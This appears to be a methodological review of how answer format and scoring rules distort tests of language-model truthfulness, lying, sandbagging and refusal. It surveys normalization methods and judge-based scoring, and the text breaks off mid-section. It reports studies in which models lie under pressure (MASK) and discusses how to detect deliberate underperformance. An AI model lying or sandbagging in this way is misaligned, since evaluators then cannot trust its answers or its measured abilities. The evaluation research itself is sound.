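# How answer format distorts measurements of truthfulness, deception and refusal in language models

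## How a model's probabilities become a score for truthfulness, lying or refusal

A large language model is a program that takes in text and returns a probability for everything that could come next. A model can give the same answer in many layouts and wordings and under different labels, and it spreads its probability over all of them. This spread, called format uncertainty, can change the result of a test for truthfulness, lying, deliberate underperformance or unwillingness to answer, even when the answer the model favors stays the same. Many of these tests nevertheless treat the probabilities as a direct reading of what the model believes or intends.

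Suppose someone asks a model what causes the seasons. The model gives 70% of its probability to the correct answer, the tilt of the Earth's axis. It gives 28% to the popular misconception that the Earth is closer to the Sun in summer, and 2% to another false answer, such as the Moon. The correct answer has five equally likely wordings, so each gets 14%, while each false answer has only one wording. A test lists one wording of each answer and takes the most probable one as the model's answer. It therefore selects the misconception, at 28%, over the correct wording, at 14%, and records a false belief, even though the model would answer correctly 70% of the time if it wrote freely.

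Many tests also rescale the probabilities of the listed answers to add up to 100%. The three listed answers hold 44% in total, so the correct answer comes out at 32% and the misconception at 64%. The other 56%, all of it on correct wordings that nobody listed, is left out of the score. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) call this loss to unlisted wordings "surface form competition" in their paper of that name.

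### From tokens to meanings

The model does not work with whole answers. It works with tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and at each step it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of an answer text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken in the light of the question and the tokens before it:

P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

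If the first token of a two-token answer has probability 0.20, and the second has probability 0.70 given the first, the answer has probability 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14. In practice, programs add the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying, which gives the same ranking. Each additional token can only lower the product or leave it unchanged, so longer answers tend to score lower whether or not they are true.

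It helps to split the probability of a text into the choices that lead to it. With every term also depending on the question:

P(text) = Σ P(layout) × P(meaning | layout) × P(wording | meaning, layout)

The sum runs over all layouts and meanings. A layout might be a bare option letter, a full sentence, or a sentence after a friendly preamble. Most complete texts have one layout and one meaning, so only one term of the sum is above zero. A fragment can have several terms above zero, because the opening token "A" may be the choice of option A or the start of the phrase "A tilted axis".

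In the seasons example, all the answers have the same layout, so the layout term is 1. The correct listed answer gets 1 × 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14 and the misconception gets 1 × 0.28 × 1 = 0.28. The meaning term is 2.5 times as large for the correct answer, but the misconception still comes out higher because its wording term is five times as large.

A test of belief should measure the probability a model gives to a meaning, however that meaning is phrased. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) states formally that if a model's confidence concerns the state of the world, it must be the same for two phrasings of one question and for two phrasings of one answer. A measure that changes with the phrasing is picking up something else. In an example from Dixon (2026), *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, "urgent review" and "immediate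 escalation" express the same judgment about a patient. One prompt gives the two phrases probabilities of .45 and .15, and an equivalent prompt gives them .20 and .40. The more probable phrase changes, but the probability of the shared meaning is .60 both times.

The layout of the reply distorts the score in a different way. Suppose the model in the seasons example answers with a bare letter 10% of the time and with a sentence 90% of the time. In sentences, it gives the correct meaning 75% of the time and the misconception 23%. In bare letters, the figures are 25% and 73%, perhaps because of a letter preference, a tendency to pick an option for its label or position regardless of its content. Across all replies, the model gives the correct meaning 0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 25% = 70% of the time. A test that looks only at letters will still report the misconception, because it ignores the 90% of replies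 that are sentences.

The obvious way to correct for the wording term is to add up the probabilities of every text that expresses the same meaning. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) define the probability of a meaning this way in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, so "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" all count toward one total. Nobody can list every such text, so they sample many replies and have another model reduce each to a short canonical answer. They then test whether the totals are calibrated, meaning that answers with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. For base models, which have learned only to predict text, the totals were well calibrated when replies were a single word or a sentence. Training to follow instructions broke the calibration, and so did letting the model reason at length before answering. The models that people test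 for lying and refusal are mostly instruction-tuned. People can still compute the totals for these models, but they can't safely read 70% as a 70% chance of being right.

Grouped probabilities are a measurement that still needs checking against something independent, and Dixon does not claim that they reveal a model's "true belief". Researchers disagree about how much corrections such as grouping can fix. Some think normalization, which adjusts a score for how likely the model finds a text or label regardless of the question, can recover the belief. Others blame the scoring method and would replace it. A more radical view is that where P(meaning | layout) really differs between layouts, the model has no belief independent of format to recover.

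### The probability of a text and confidence in a claim

Holtzman and colleagues argued in 2021 that different wordings of one concept compete for probability. Jiang and colleagues, in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2021), added up a model's probability over paraphrases of each answer. Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (2022) that the probabilities of a model like GPT-3 express uncertainty over ways of wording a claim, not over the claim itself. If a claim has many paraphrases, each may have a low probability even when the model has no real doubt about the claim. They added that summing over paraphrases is feasible for simple claims but not for complex ones, whose paraphrases are vast in number and hard to demarcate.

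Lin and colleagues compared three measures of confidence on arithmetic questions. The answer logit is the normalized log-probability of the answer the model wrote. The indirect logit is the probability of the token "True" after a true-or-false question is appended to that answer. The verbalized probability is the confidence the model states in words or numbers, such as "Medium" or "61%". They trained GPT-3 to produce the indirect logit and the verbalized probability on addition and subtraction problems, left the answer logit untrained, and tested all three on other kinds of problems. The error below is the mean squared gap between confidence and correctness, in percent, so lower is better.

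| Measure | Questions with several right answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalized probability | 22.0 | 15.5 |
| Indirect logit | 33.7 | 11.7 |
| Answer logit | 37.4 | 10.4 |
| Same confidence for every answer | 34.1 | 15.3 |

The answer logit did best where each question had a single right answer. It did worst, behind even a constant guess, where there were several, because the model's probability is split among them. For example, one test question asks for any prime number below 208, and there are 46 of them. A model that is certain to name a prime may still give each one a probability of only a few percent. Probability is split the same way in the seasons example, but among paraphrases of one answer.

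The comparison is not perfectly fair, since two of the measures were trained and the answer logit was not. Verbalized probability also still depends partly on format. The trained GPT-3 seems to have produced only percentages it had seen as tokens in training, so a stated "61%" is also a choice among available strings. But verbalized probability does avoid dividing the model's confidence among many correct texts.

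### Three ways of reading an answer

Likelihood scoring computes the probability of each listed answer text and takes the highest as the model's answer. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, describe how their widely used testing software, lm-eval, does this without the model writing anything. It appends each answer to the question, runs the model, adds up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens and compares the totals. This suits multiple-choice questions, where one of a fixed set of answers must be picked, but the model need not see the options. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, distinguish a version that shows only the question and scores full answer texts, a version that lists lettered options and scores the letters, and a hybrid that lists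 the options without letters and scores the full texts.

Listing the answer options in the prompt can change a model's score substantially. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions that nearly all have four options, Biderman and colleagues found that Mixtral-8x7B rose from 56.7% to 81.3% when they listed lettered options instead of scoring answer texts the model had not been shown. Falcon-7B fell from 40.2% to 25.9%, about what guessing would give. The lettered version therefore requires an extra skill, matching an answer to its label, which some models have and others lack. Qian and colleagues ranked six small Norwegian models under two set-ups with different answer formats and got a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of −0.6, which means that 12 of the 15 pairs of models changed order. The set-ups also differed in normalization, metric and averaging over tasks, so the whole reversal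 cannot be attributed to answer format.

In first-token scoring, the evaluator shows the model lettered options, compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and so on as the first token of the reply, and takes the most probable letter as the answer. This takes little compute, and it suited early base models. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that those models followed instructions so poorly that their written continuations were hard to interpret, so the ranking of options was a better guide. An instruction-tuned model, however, may begin with "Sure" or an apology. The letters then have only the probability left over from these likely openings, and the top-ranked letter may not match the answer the model goes on to write.

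In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often a model's first-token choice differs from its written answer. Under the loosest instruction, the two differed on 66.2% of opinion questions for Llama2-7b-Chat, a small chat model from 2023, and on 13.3% for the 70-billion-parameter version. On MMLU, a large exam-style benchmark, the small model scored 41.0% by its written answers and 34.9% by first tokens. These models are old and the gap shrank with size, so the figures shouldn't be used as estimates for current systems. The paper also found that a sample question ending in "Answer: C" in the prompt affected the first-token choice far more than the written answer. With that sample, first-token scoring had the 70-billion model choosing C about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread much more evenly.

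In judged scoring, the model writes a full reply, and a person or another model decides what it means. This works for both the multiple-choice format and the open-ended format, which poses the same question without listed answers. It is almost the only choice for many commercial models because, as Biderman and colleagues note, many commercial interfaces do not provide log-probabilities. Because the judge groups different wordings that have the same meaning, the competition between them mostly disappears.

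To save money, evaluators often search the reply for a fixed pattern instead of using a model judge, but this makes the score depend on the answer's format again. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) asked 36 models to end their replies with "Final answer:" and compared pattern matching with a model judge's labels. On multiple-choice tasks, pattern matching lowered Qwen-3 32B's accuracy by 23.8 points and its ranking by about 18 places. Almost all of this drop came from replies that had the required ending but whose answer text didn't exactly match the reference. The judge's labels agreed with human annotators 97.5% of the time.

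That is reassuring for questions with a known reference answer, but less so in general. Biderman and colleagues observe that the best automatic tools for deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing are the very models being evaluated. A judge also determines only what a reply means, so it cannot correct for a question layout that pushed the model toward a different answer.

Some tests use a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, instead of its reply. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, on these activations to predict a property such as truth or deception. Lin and colleagues used a simple probe on GPT-3's numerical representation of a question and answer to predict whether the answer was right.

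The usual score for such a detector is AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a lie detector gives two lies 0.9 and 0.4 and two true statements 0.6 and 0.2. It orders three of the four possible pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1 is perfect, and 0 means every pair is in the wrong order. AUROC measures how well the detector separates the two classes, but not which feature it uses to do so. If all the lies in a data set are in one layout and all the true statements in another, a probe that detects layout will score 1. Layout is then a confound, a feature that varies with the thing being measured, so the score may reflect either.

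### What the tests infer

A truthfulness test counts true answers. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) argues that this count measures accuracy, the match between a model's beliefs and the facts, rather than honesty. It defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent that the receiver accept it as true. By this definition, a model that repeats a misconception it holds is inaccurate but isn't lying.

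To apply the definition, Ren and colleagues need to know what the model believes. They ask it the question three times in neutral terms, adding two indirect questions when the answer is yes or no, and count a belief only if the replies agree. This may be called the model's default belief, meaning what it consistently says as its ordinary assistant self when nothing rewards a false answer. A separate prompt then pressures the model to state a falsehood. A model judge extracts the claim from each reply, and a program compares the claims. Evasive replies and cases without a stable belief do not count as lies.

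Ten well-known models of the time lied in between 26.6% and 63.0% of cases by this method. Across 27 models, those with more training compute were more accurate but, if anything, less honest, which is good evidence that the two scores measure different things. The pipeline agreed with manual labels in 86.4% of 150 checked cases, so about one verdict in seven is open to dispute. A more basic problem is that the method builds the intent to deceive into the scenarios and doesn't check for it in individual replies. The pressure prompt may ask for a press statement where the neutral prompt asks a plain question, so the layout changes along with the incentive. Counting a mismatch between the replies as a lie therefore assumes that the incentive caused it, not the layout.

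Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test of ability. *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) explains one way to look for it, borrowed from clinical tests for faked impairment. Someone who guesses on two-option questions will get about half of them right, and will get 30 or fewer right out of 100 only about once in 25,000 attempts. A person who scores that low has almost certainly recognized the right answers and avoided them.

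The inference is weaker for language models. Cacioli lists other routes to a score below chance, including artifacts of how the program picks tokens and strategies that exploit the structure of the options. A preference for one letter can also be enough. If E is the correct answer to 4% of the questions on a ten-option test, a model that always answers E will score 4%, well below the chance rate of 10%, even if it knows none of the answers.

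A refusal rate is the share of requests that a model is counted as declining, and researchers usually infer the model's willingness to answer from it. The rate depends on how refusals are counted, and *Measuring What Matters* (2025) lists the common methods as a search for key phrases, a trained classifier and a model judge. Researchers must also decide what counts as a refusal. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), the judge counts a reply as a refusal if it gives no substantive help, and also if it offers a safe alternative. Two model judges applying this rule agreed closely (Cohen's kappa was 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Native speakers who checked the main judge's labels agreed with it about as well in most languages, but kappa was only 0.56 in Telugu, largely because of four prompts.

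A model can word a refusal in many ways. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compares ways of counting refusals in 200 replies, 94 of which human annotators had labeled as refusals. A search for 31 stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot" missed 41 of the 94, mostly polite or indirect ones, and wrongly flagged about four other replies. The refusal rate is therefore 47% by human reading and about 28% by phrase search. A model that learned to decline more indirectly would appear to refuse less under the phrase search, even if it still declined the same requests.

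First-token scoring can hide refusals completely because some answer letter always has the highest probability. Wang and colleagues found that Llama2-7b-Chat's written replies refused every question in the moral scenarios section of MMLU, so it failed the section. First-token scoring still assigned it answers and a much higher score.

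## The view that normalization can recover the belief

The most optimistic view is that a model has a stable preference among meanings, and that the spread of its probability over wordings and labels biases the scores. On this view, researchers can measure the bias separately, and a good enough correction will remove it and recover the preference.

An early result on GPT-3 shows why this view is appealing. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) had the model label film reviews as positive or negative after a few labeled examples in the prompt. Reordering those examples moved the accuracy of a small GPT-3 from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%. Under one prompt that made the model answer "Positive" far too often, the scores still separated good reviews from bad ones. Counting a review as positive only when that label got more than 68% of the probability, instead of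 50%, would have raised accuracy to 94%. The prompt had shifted all the scores in one direction but left their order mostly intact, which made the shift easy to undo.

Most of the corrections date from 2021 to 2024, and researchers tested them on models that are now obsolete. The accuracy figures are therefore out of date, but several of the formulas are still used daily.

### Dividing by the question-free probability

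Holtzman and colleagues proposed to compare how likely an answer is after the question with how likely it is without it:

score = P(answer | question) / P(answer | domain premise)

The logarithm of this ratio is the domain-conditional pointwise mutual information, or PMI. The domain premise is a short string that suits the kind of task but contains no question. It was "? the answer is:" for CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. Holtzman and colleagues first tried the probability of the answer with no context at all, but the estimates varied wildly because GPT-2 and GPT-3 were not trained to estimate the probability of excerpts without context.

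In the seasons example, the listed correct wording has a probability of 14%, the misconception 28% and the third answer 2%. Suppose that without the question these texts would have probabilities of 1%, 7% and 0.1%. Dividing the first set by the second gives ratios of 14, 4 and 20. If the test lists only the correct answer and the misconception, PMI picks the correct answer, whereas raw probability would pick the misconception. If the test lists all three, PMI picks the third answer, which is false and which the model would give only 2% of the time.

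The reason becomes clear when the ratio is split into meaning and wording:

P(text | question) / P(text | no question) = [P(meaning | question) / P(meaning | no question)] × [P(wording | meaning, question) / P(wording | meaning, no question)]

PMI assumes that the last bracket is about the same for every answer, meaning that the question changes what the model means but not how it phrases a given meaning. If that assumption holds exactly, the listed correct wording has a fifth of its meaning's probability with or without the question. The meaning then has a probability of 5% without the question, and 70% divided by 5% is again 14. The wording no longer affects the score, as intended, but the score is now the factor by which the question raised the meaning's probability, and for the third answer that factor is 20. To get from 14 back to 70%, a tester would have to multiply by the 5%, which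 requires adding up the probabilities of all the wordings of the correct answer, the step PMI was supposed to make unnecessary.

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) make the same criticism in general terms in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*. They see no reason in principle why PMI should select the answer that would be most probable if all its wordings were counted. An answer that suits many questions gets a low score because it has a high probability even without the question. PMI therefore replaces competition among the wordings of an answer with competition among the questions it could answer.

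In practice the method often worked well. Holtzman and colleagues compared scoring rules on 16 test sets with eight sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Depending on the size, PMI was best or tied for best on between 62.5% and 87% of the sets. These are some of the accuracies for the largest GPT-3, in percent:

| Test set | Unadjusted | Length-normalized | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science facts) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
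| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 40.2 | 43.2 | 45.5 |
| ARC Easy (easier school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

The last two rows show PMI failing on HellaSwag and ARC Easy. Many wrong endings in HellaSwag are strange text in themselves, so their low probability without the question helps identify them as wrong. PMI divides by that probability, which removes the clue. In ARC Easy, the right answers are often stock phrases that are likely in any context, so PMI lowers their scores.

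Holtzman and colleagues also tried to show that PMI had worked by correcting for competition between wordings. They used COPA, which has items such as "The bar closed because", followed by either "it was crowded" or "it was 3 AM". They reversed the items, so that each candidate answer came first and the model scored the same ending, "the bar closed". Different wordings of an answer can't compete for probability when the model scores only that ending. In the original order, changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowered the answer's log-probability from about −16 to about −20, making it roughly 55 times less likely. In the reversed order, the ending scored about −12 with either version, which cleanly demonstrates that the competition exists.

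The test with reversed items is weaker evidence about where the gains came from. If competition was holding back the unadjusted scores, they should have improved on the reversed items, which remove it. They improved for only four of the eight models, and for the largest they fell from 85.2% to 83.6%. PMI reached 89.2% on the original items, well above what any rule achieved on the reversed ones. Holtzman and colleagues attribute the difference to the more natural phrasing of the originals. That's plausible, but it would mean the two versions differ in more than competition.

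All of these gains are in accuracy, which creates a further difficulty for measuring beliefs. Suppose a model holds the misconception about the seasons, but the listed true answer is the easier text to produce. A correction that faithfully recovered the model's belief would then lower its score. Higher accuracy is a sign of recovered belief only if the model already favors the true answer, and a truthfulness test is meant to find out whether it does.

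### Dividing by length

The oldest correction deals only with the penalty on long answers. It replaces the sum of the token log-probabilities with their average over the n tokens of the answer:

score = (1/n) × Σ log P(token j | question, earlier tokens)

Some programs divide by the number of characters or bytes instead, which makes scores easier to compare between models that tokenize text differently. Dividing by length assumes that improbability builds up at a steady rate along a text, regardless of its content.

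Holtzman and colleagues suggest that length normalization may work because it roughly approximates PMI. The usual way of building a vocabulary makes most tokens about equally frequent, so the number of tokens in an answer tracks how improbable the answer is without the question. The calculations still differ, because PMI subtracts a logarithm and length normalization divides by a count. In the seasons example, if the correct wording has four tokens and the misconception two, the average probabilities per token (geometric means) are 0.61 and 0.53, and the correct answer scores higher. If the lengths are swapped while the model's view of the seasons stays the same, the averages become 0.37 and 0.73, and the misconception scores higher.

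*Evalita-LLM* (2025), a benchmark of Italian tasks, reports both unadjusted and byte-normalized accuracy. When the answers are single letters, there is almost nothing to normalize. On a task whose answers varied slightly in length, normalization unexpectedly lowered the accuracy of most models.

Researchers now choose the correction test by test. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) applies PMI to ARC Challenge, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, and character-length normalization to ARC Easy, HellaSwag and three others. These choices fit the pattern in the 2021 results fairly well. Choosing by test is sensible when comparing models on ability, where the aim is to let each model show what it can do. For a truthfulness test it is close to circular, because choosing the rule that yields the most true answers builds the desired result into the test.

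The choice of scoring rule can matter a great deal. *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026) scored options such as "moves", which is one token, and "stays still", which is three. Three scoring rules, including PMI, agreed on the chosen option only 58.0% and 63.4% of the time. The study used PMI as its main rule because that choice was fixed in advance. This prevents anyone from picking a rule for the result it gives, but it can't show that PMI was closer to the model's preference than the other two.

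### Estimating the preference for a label

When the answers are labels, such as "Positive" and "Negative" or the letters A to D, the bias affects a small, fixed set of tokens, so researchers can estimate it more directly. Zhao and colleagues did this by replacing the film review in the prompt with a content-free input, "N/A", while keeping the rest of the prompt, including the examples. An unbiased model would split its probability evenly between "Positive" and "Negative", but GPT-3 gave 61.8% to "Positive".

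Their method, contextual calibration, rescales the label probabilities p so that the content-free input comes out even:

q = softmax(Wp + b), with W = diag(p_cf)⁻¹ and b = 0

Here p_cf holds the label probabilities for the content-free input. Since the softmax function does not change the ranking, the rule amounts to dividing each label's probability by its probability for "N/A". A review that gets 60% for "Positive" and 40% for "Negative" then scores 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 for "Positive" and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05 for "Negative", so the label changes to "Negative". One of the larger gains was on sorting news articles by topic, where the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy rose from 43.9% to 73.9% without any examples in the prompt.

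The method assumes that the input has no content and that an even split is the right response to it. Zhao and colleagues tried nine versions of the input, including nonsense strings, on the news task. All of them improved on the 48.5% accuracy without calibration, but the results ranged from 57.3% to 66.5%. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a case where the assumption fails. If the task is to judge whether one text follows from another, and "N/A" stands in for both, the model leans toward saying that it does. This is reasonable because the two texts are identical, but calibration corrects for it as a bias and pushes every later answer the other way. A true-or-false test could have the same problem, because "N/A" is not a true statement and a lean toward "False" may be correct.

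Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, found that all 20 models they tested preferred some option letters over others. Moving every correct answer on MMLU to position A raised Llama-30B's accuracy from 53.1% to 68.2%, and moving them all to D lowered it to 41.2%. To find out whether the letter or the position was responsible, they measured how much GPT-3.5 Turbo's success at finding correct answers varied between letters. The standard deviation was 5.5 points in the normal layout and 5.1 when the letters appeared in scrambled order, but only 1.0 when they removed the letters. The letters therefore caused most of the variation in this model, though position also mattered in some others.

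Their correction, PriDe, states the optimistic view in its purest form. It splits the probability of a letter into two factors:

P(letter i | question, ordering) ∝ P_prior(letter i | question) × P_debiased(content shown at i | question)

Zheng and colleagues describe the second factor as the model's "true belief about the option content". To estimate the first factor, the letter preference, they rotate the contents through the letters so that each content appears once under each letter. They then average the log-probability of each letter over the rotations. Every content contributes equally to every letter's average, so the effects of content cancel and leave only the letter preference. They divide the observed probabilities by this preference to get the corrected ones.

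In a version of the seasons question that lists only the misconception, as A, and the tilt, as B, the model gives A 63% and B 37%. With the contents swapped, it gives A 90% and B 10%. It chooses A both times, so the two orderings yield opposite answers. The geometric mean of each letter's two probabilities is 0.75 for A and 0.19 for B, which rescales to a letter preference of about 80 to 20. Dividing each probability by the preference for its letter, then rescaling, gives the tilt about 70% in both orderings.

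PriDe does this with little computation by estimating the preference on about 5% of the questions and applying it to the rest. A preference estimated in one subject area worked reasonably well in others, though accuracy fell slightly when the areas were very different. PriDe mostly changed answers that the model had given with low confidence, and the new answer was usually one of the model's original top two. This pattern is probably the best evidence that something stable underlies the model's choice of letter.

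The method works only if the two factors are independent, so the letters must not interact with the order or content of the options. An option like "all of the above" breaks this rule because its meaning changes when it moves. The letter preference also depends as much on the prompt as on the model. Llama-30B avoided C when the prompt contained no examples and favored C when it contained five. Zheng and colleagues' method can therefore recover a preference among contents within one lettered layout, but it cannot show that the model would express the same preference in a sentence.

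A newer proposal estimates the bias without using any test questions. Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025), in *SCOPE*, prompted models a thousand times with a request to pick one of several random strings and recorded how often each position won. They then changed the test instead of the score, by putting the correct answer most often where the model is least inclined to look. If p_i is the share of null prompts on which the model picks position i, the correct answer goes to position i with probability

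q_i = (1/p_i) / Σ(1/p_j)

A model that chooses by position alone will then be right at a rate of Σ p_i q_i = n / Σ(1/p_j). For n options, this rate is at most 1/n, and it equals 1/n only if the model has no position preference. This makes lucky guesses rare, but it also lowers the chance level. A model that picks the first of two positions 80% of the time, regardless of content, will score 32%. Anyone who still took 50% as the chance level could mistake that score for deliberate avoidance of the right answers.

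In one of their own tests, of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on MMLU, the rate was 0.4%. With four options, the rate can be that low only if nearly all the correct answers were in positions that the model almost never picked on null prompts. A preference this extreme more likely reflects how the model handles meaningless choices than how it handles real questions.

Jeong and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet each of 500 CommonsenseQA questions five times, before and after applying SCOPE. The number it answered correctly every time rose from 337 to 398, and the number it answered wrongly every time rose from 34 to 59. The number it answered correctly at least three times out of five barely changed, from 419 to 417. SCOPE also removes the letters and moves the most similar wrong option away from the right one, so these results can't be attributed to the null prompts alone. The model's choices became more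 consistent, and an optimistic reading is that SCOPE revealed more of its preferences, including the mistaken ones. But some other feature of the new layout could also have made the choices more consistent, and these counts can't separate the two explanations.

### When competition can change the answer

Until 2023, researchers mostly inferred competition between wordings from the accuracy that a correction gained. Wiegreffe and colleagues gave it a formula. For each listed answer ℓ, let G(ℓ) be the set of all texts with the same meaning, including ℓ itself. Surface form competition is then the probability that goes to the unlisted members of these sets:

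SFC = Σ [P(G(ℓ) | question) − P(ℓ | question)]

In the seasons example with all three answers listed, the competition is (0.70 − 0.14) + 0 + 0 = 0.56. Computing it normally requires a full list of synonyms, but it can't exceed the probability that falls outside the listed answers, which is 1 minus their total probability.

From this they derive a condition under which competition cannot have changed the model's choice:

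1 − Σ P(ℓ | question) < P(top answer | question) − P(second answer | question)

In their example, "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, which leaves 0.10. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", the total would be 0.45, and "whirlpool bath" would still win. In the seasons example, 0.56 is left over and the gap is only 0.14, so the condition fails. Competition could therefore have changed the answer, though the failure doesn't prove that it did.

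Testers can run this check on any model with visible probabilities. Listing the options in the prompt, with one or two solved examples, pushed nearly all the probability onto the listed answers. For instruction-tuned models given two examples, competition could have changed at most 5% of the answers, which left little for PMI to correct.

Removing the competition did not reliably make the models more accurate. On MMLU, the rank correlation between the probability on the listed answers and accuracy was 1.00 for FLAN-T5 and 0.98 for text-davinci-003, two instruction-tuned models from 2022. It was −0.84 for two base models, GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B. The base models were most accurate when they saw only the question, even though they put the least probability on the listed answers in that format.

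The total probability a model puts on the listed answers can rise with little change in its accuracy. When Wiegreffe and colleagues showed models the MMLU options without any question, that probability rose from about 0% to 67% on average, while accuracy stayed near chance. Adding the question raised the probability by only 3 more points but accuracy by 12. A model can learn from the options which texts count as answers, but it needs the question to judge which of them is better. A high total probability on the listed answers therefore shows that the model has picked up the format, but is only weak evidence that it knows the answer.

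PMI always improved accuracy when the options were hidden, and it generally lowered accuracy for the strongest models. Wiegreffe and colleagues concluded that testers should hide the options from base models and normalize, but show lettered options to instruction-tuned models without normalizing. They tested only six models, and FLAN-T5 had trained on two of the three test sets, so the exact boundary between the two cases is uncertain. But for instruction-tuned models, showing the options already removes the problem that PMI corrects, and PMI also introduces the bias against popular answers.

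*How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) still includes PMI among the scoring rules it compares, but it studies base models, where the case for PMI is strongest.

### Adding up meanings instead

Wiegreffe and colleagues also define a prediction free of competition as the listed answer whose whole set G(ℓ) has the highest probability. In the seasons example, that answer is the tilt, at 70%, whether the test lists two answers or three. They thought this prediction could rarely be computed exactly and that sampling gave only a noisy approximation. But the most convincing form of the optimistic view now relies on that approximation.

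*Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced the procedure, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested it widely. The model writes several answers to one question. Another model then checks whether each of two answers implies the other, and if so they go into the same cluster. The share of the answers in a cluster c estimates the probability of its meaning, and the semantic entropy measures how spread out these probabilities are:

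H = −Σ P(c) × log P(c)

If the model's own probabilities are available, they can replace the simple counts. In the seasons example, the entropy (with natural logarithms) is 1.81 over texts and 0.68 over meanings. It is higher over texts because the correct answer is split five ways. *HalluScan* (2026) also divides the entropy by the logarithm of the number of samples, so that the result runs from 0 to 1.

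Farquhar and colleagues used semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, to predict which answers would be wrong. Over 30 combinations of models and tasks, it had an average AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy over texts. A classifier they trained on the models' internal activations reached 0.687. Since the grouping is the main difference between the two entropies, the gap between their scores is good evidence that much of the spread over texts is unrelated to doubt about the answer.

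The clusters depend on a judgment about which answers mean the same thing. When asked when a television service was launched, Llama 2 sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year. The method put these compatible answers in separate clusters and reported uncertainty. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) argues that semantic entropy alone is unreliable because the text probabilities can shift considerably when the model changes slightly. Entropy also measures only how consistent the model's answers are. Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not help when a model has learned a common misconception or lies in pursuit of a reward, since it may then give the same false answer every time. The cluster probabilities are more useful than the entropy for measuring belief, because they show which answer the model is most likely to give.

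The strongest argument that these probabilities reflect something real in the model is Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation of why base models are well calibrated over meanings. Suppose that, across many questions, a model assigns 70% probability to the meaning it rates most likely, but that meaning is right only 60% of the time. Slightly lowering the probability of every wording of that meaning would improve the model's predictions of text. Training rewards such improvements, so it should already have made any that are easy to learn.

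This one is easy to learn only if the model can predict, before it writes the first token, how likely its answer is to have each meaning. To test this, a small add-on was trained to predict the distribution of a model's answers from the question alone, using base models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on grade-school math. The model tended to be well calibrated where the add-on predicted well. Only part of the explanation is fully proved, and the rest is a conjecture that fits more than 650 experiments. Still, it's hard to see how the add-on could succeed if the model had no preference among meanings until it had chosen its words.

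The experiments do not establish that the preference stays the same from one layout to another. Models were about as well calibrated when answering in single words as in full sentences, but calibration is an average over many questions. A model could be right on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence in both styles and still give different answers to the same question.

Post-training is the larger obstacle. In one family of models based on Mistral-7B, calibration held up fairly well after training on example replies but deteriorated badly after direct preference optimization, a further stage that trains a model to favor the replies people prefer. Reasoning at length also disturbed calibration, but less harmfully. On grade-school math, base models that reasoned first gave the right answer more often than any other on nearly every question, but by smaller margins than their accuracy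 warranted. Many tests of belief use only the most frequent answer, so inaccurate percentages of this kind would not affect them.

*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) tries to restore the link by training. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and the training rewards correct answers and also rewards agreement in meaning when the answers are right, but not when they are wrong. This could make agreement a better guide to when users should trust an answer. It is limited as a way of measuring belief, because the resulting probabilities describe the retrained model instead of the original.

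## The view that the scoring method creates the problem

Normalization tries to correct the results of likelihood scoring, but other researchers would replace likelihood scoring. They think that current models mostly give the same answer however a tester lays out the question, and that models look erratic because crude scoring misses answers in an unexpected form. If they are right, the remedy is to have a judge score the answers.

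Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, make this case most directly. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates per benchmark. A template is the fixed text around a question. The templates differed in their instructions and, for multiple-choice questions, in how they labeled the options and what form of reply they requested. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the team scored four open models in two ways, by the likelihood each model assigned to the options and by a judge model's verdict on its reply. The judge, usually Gemini 2.0 Flash, received the question and decided whether the reply matched the reference answer.

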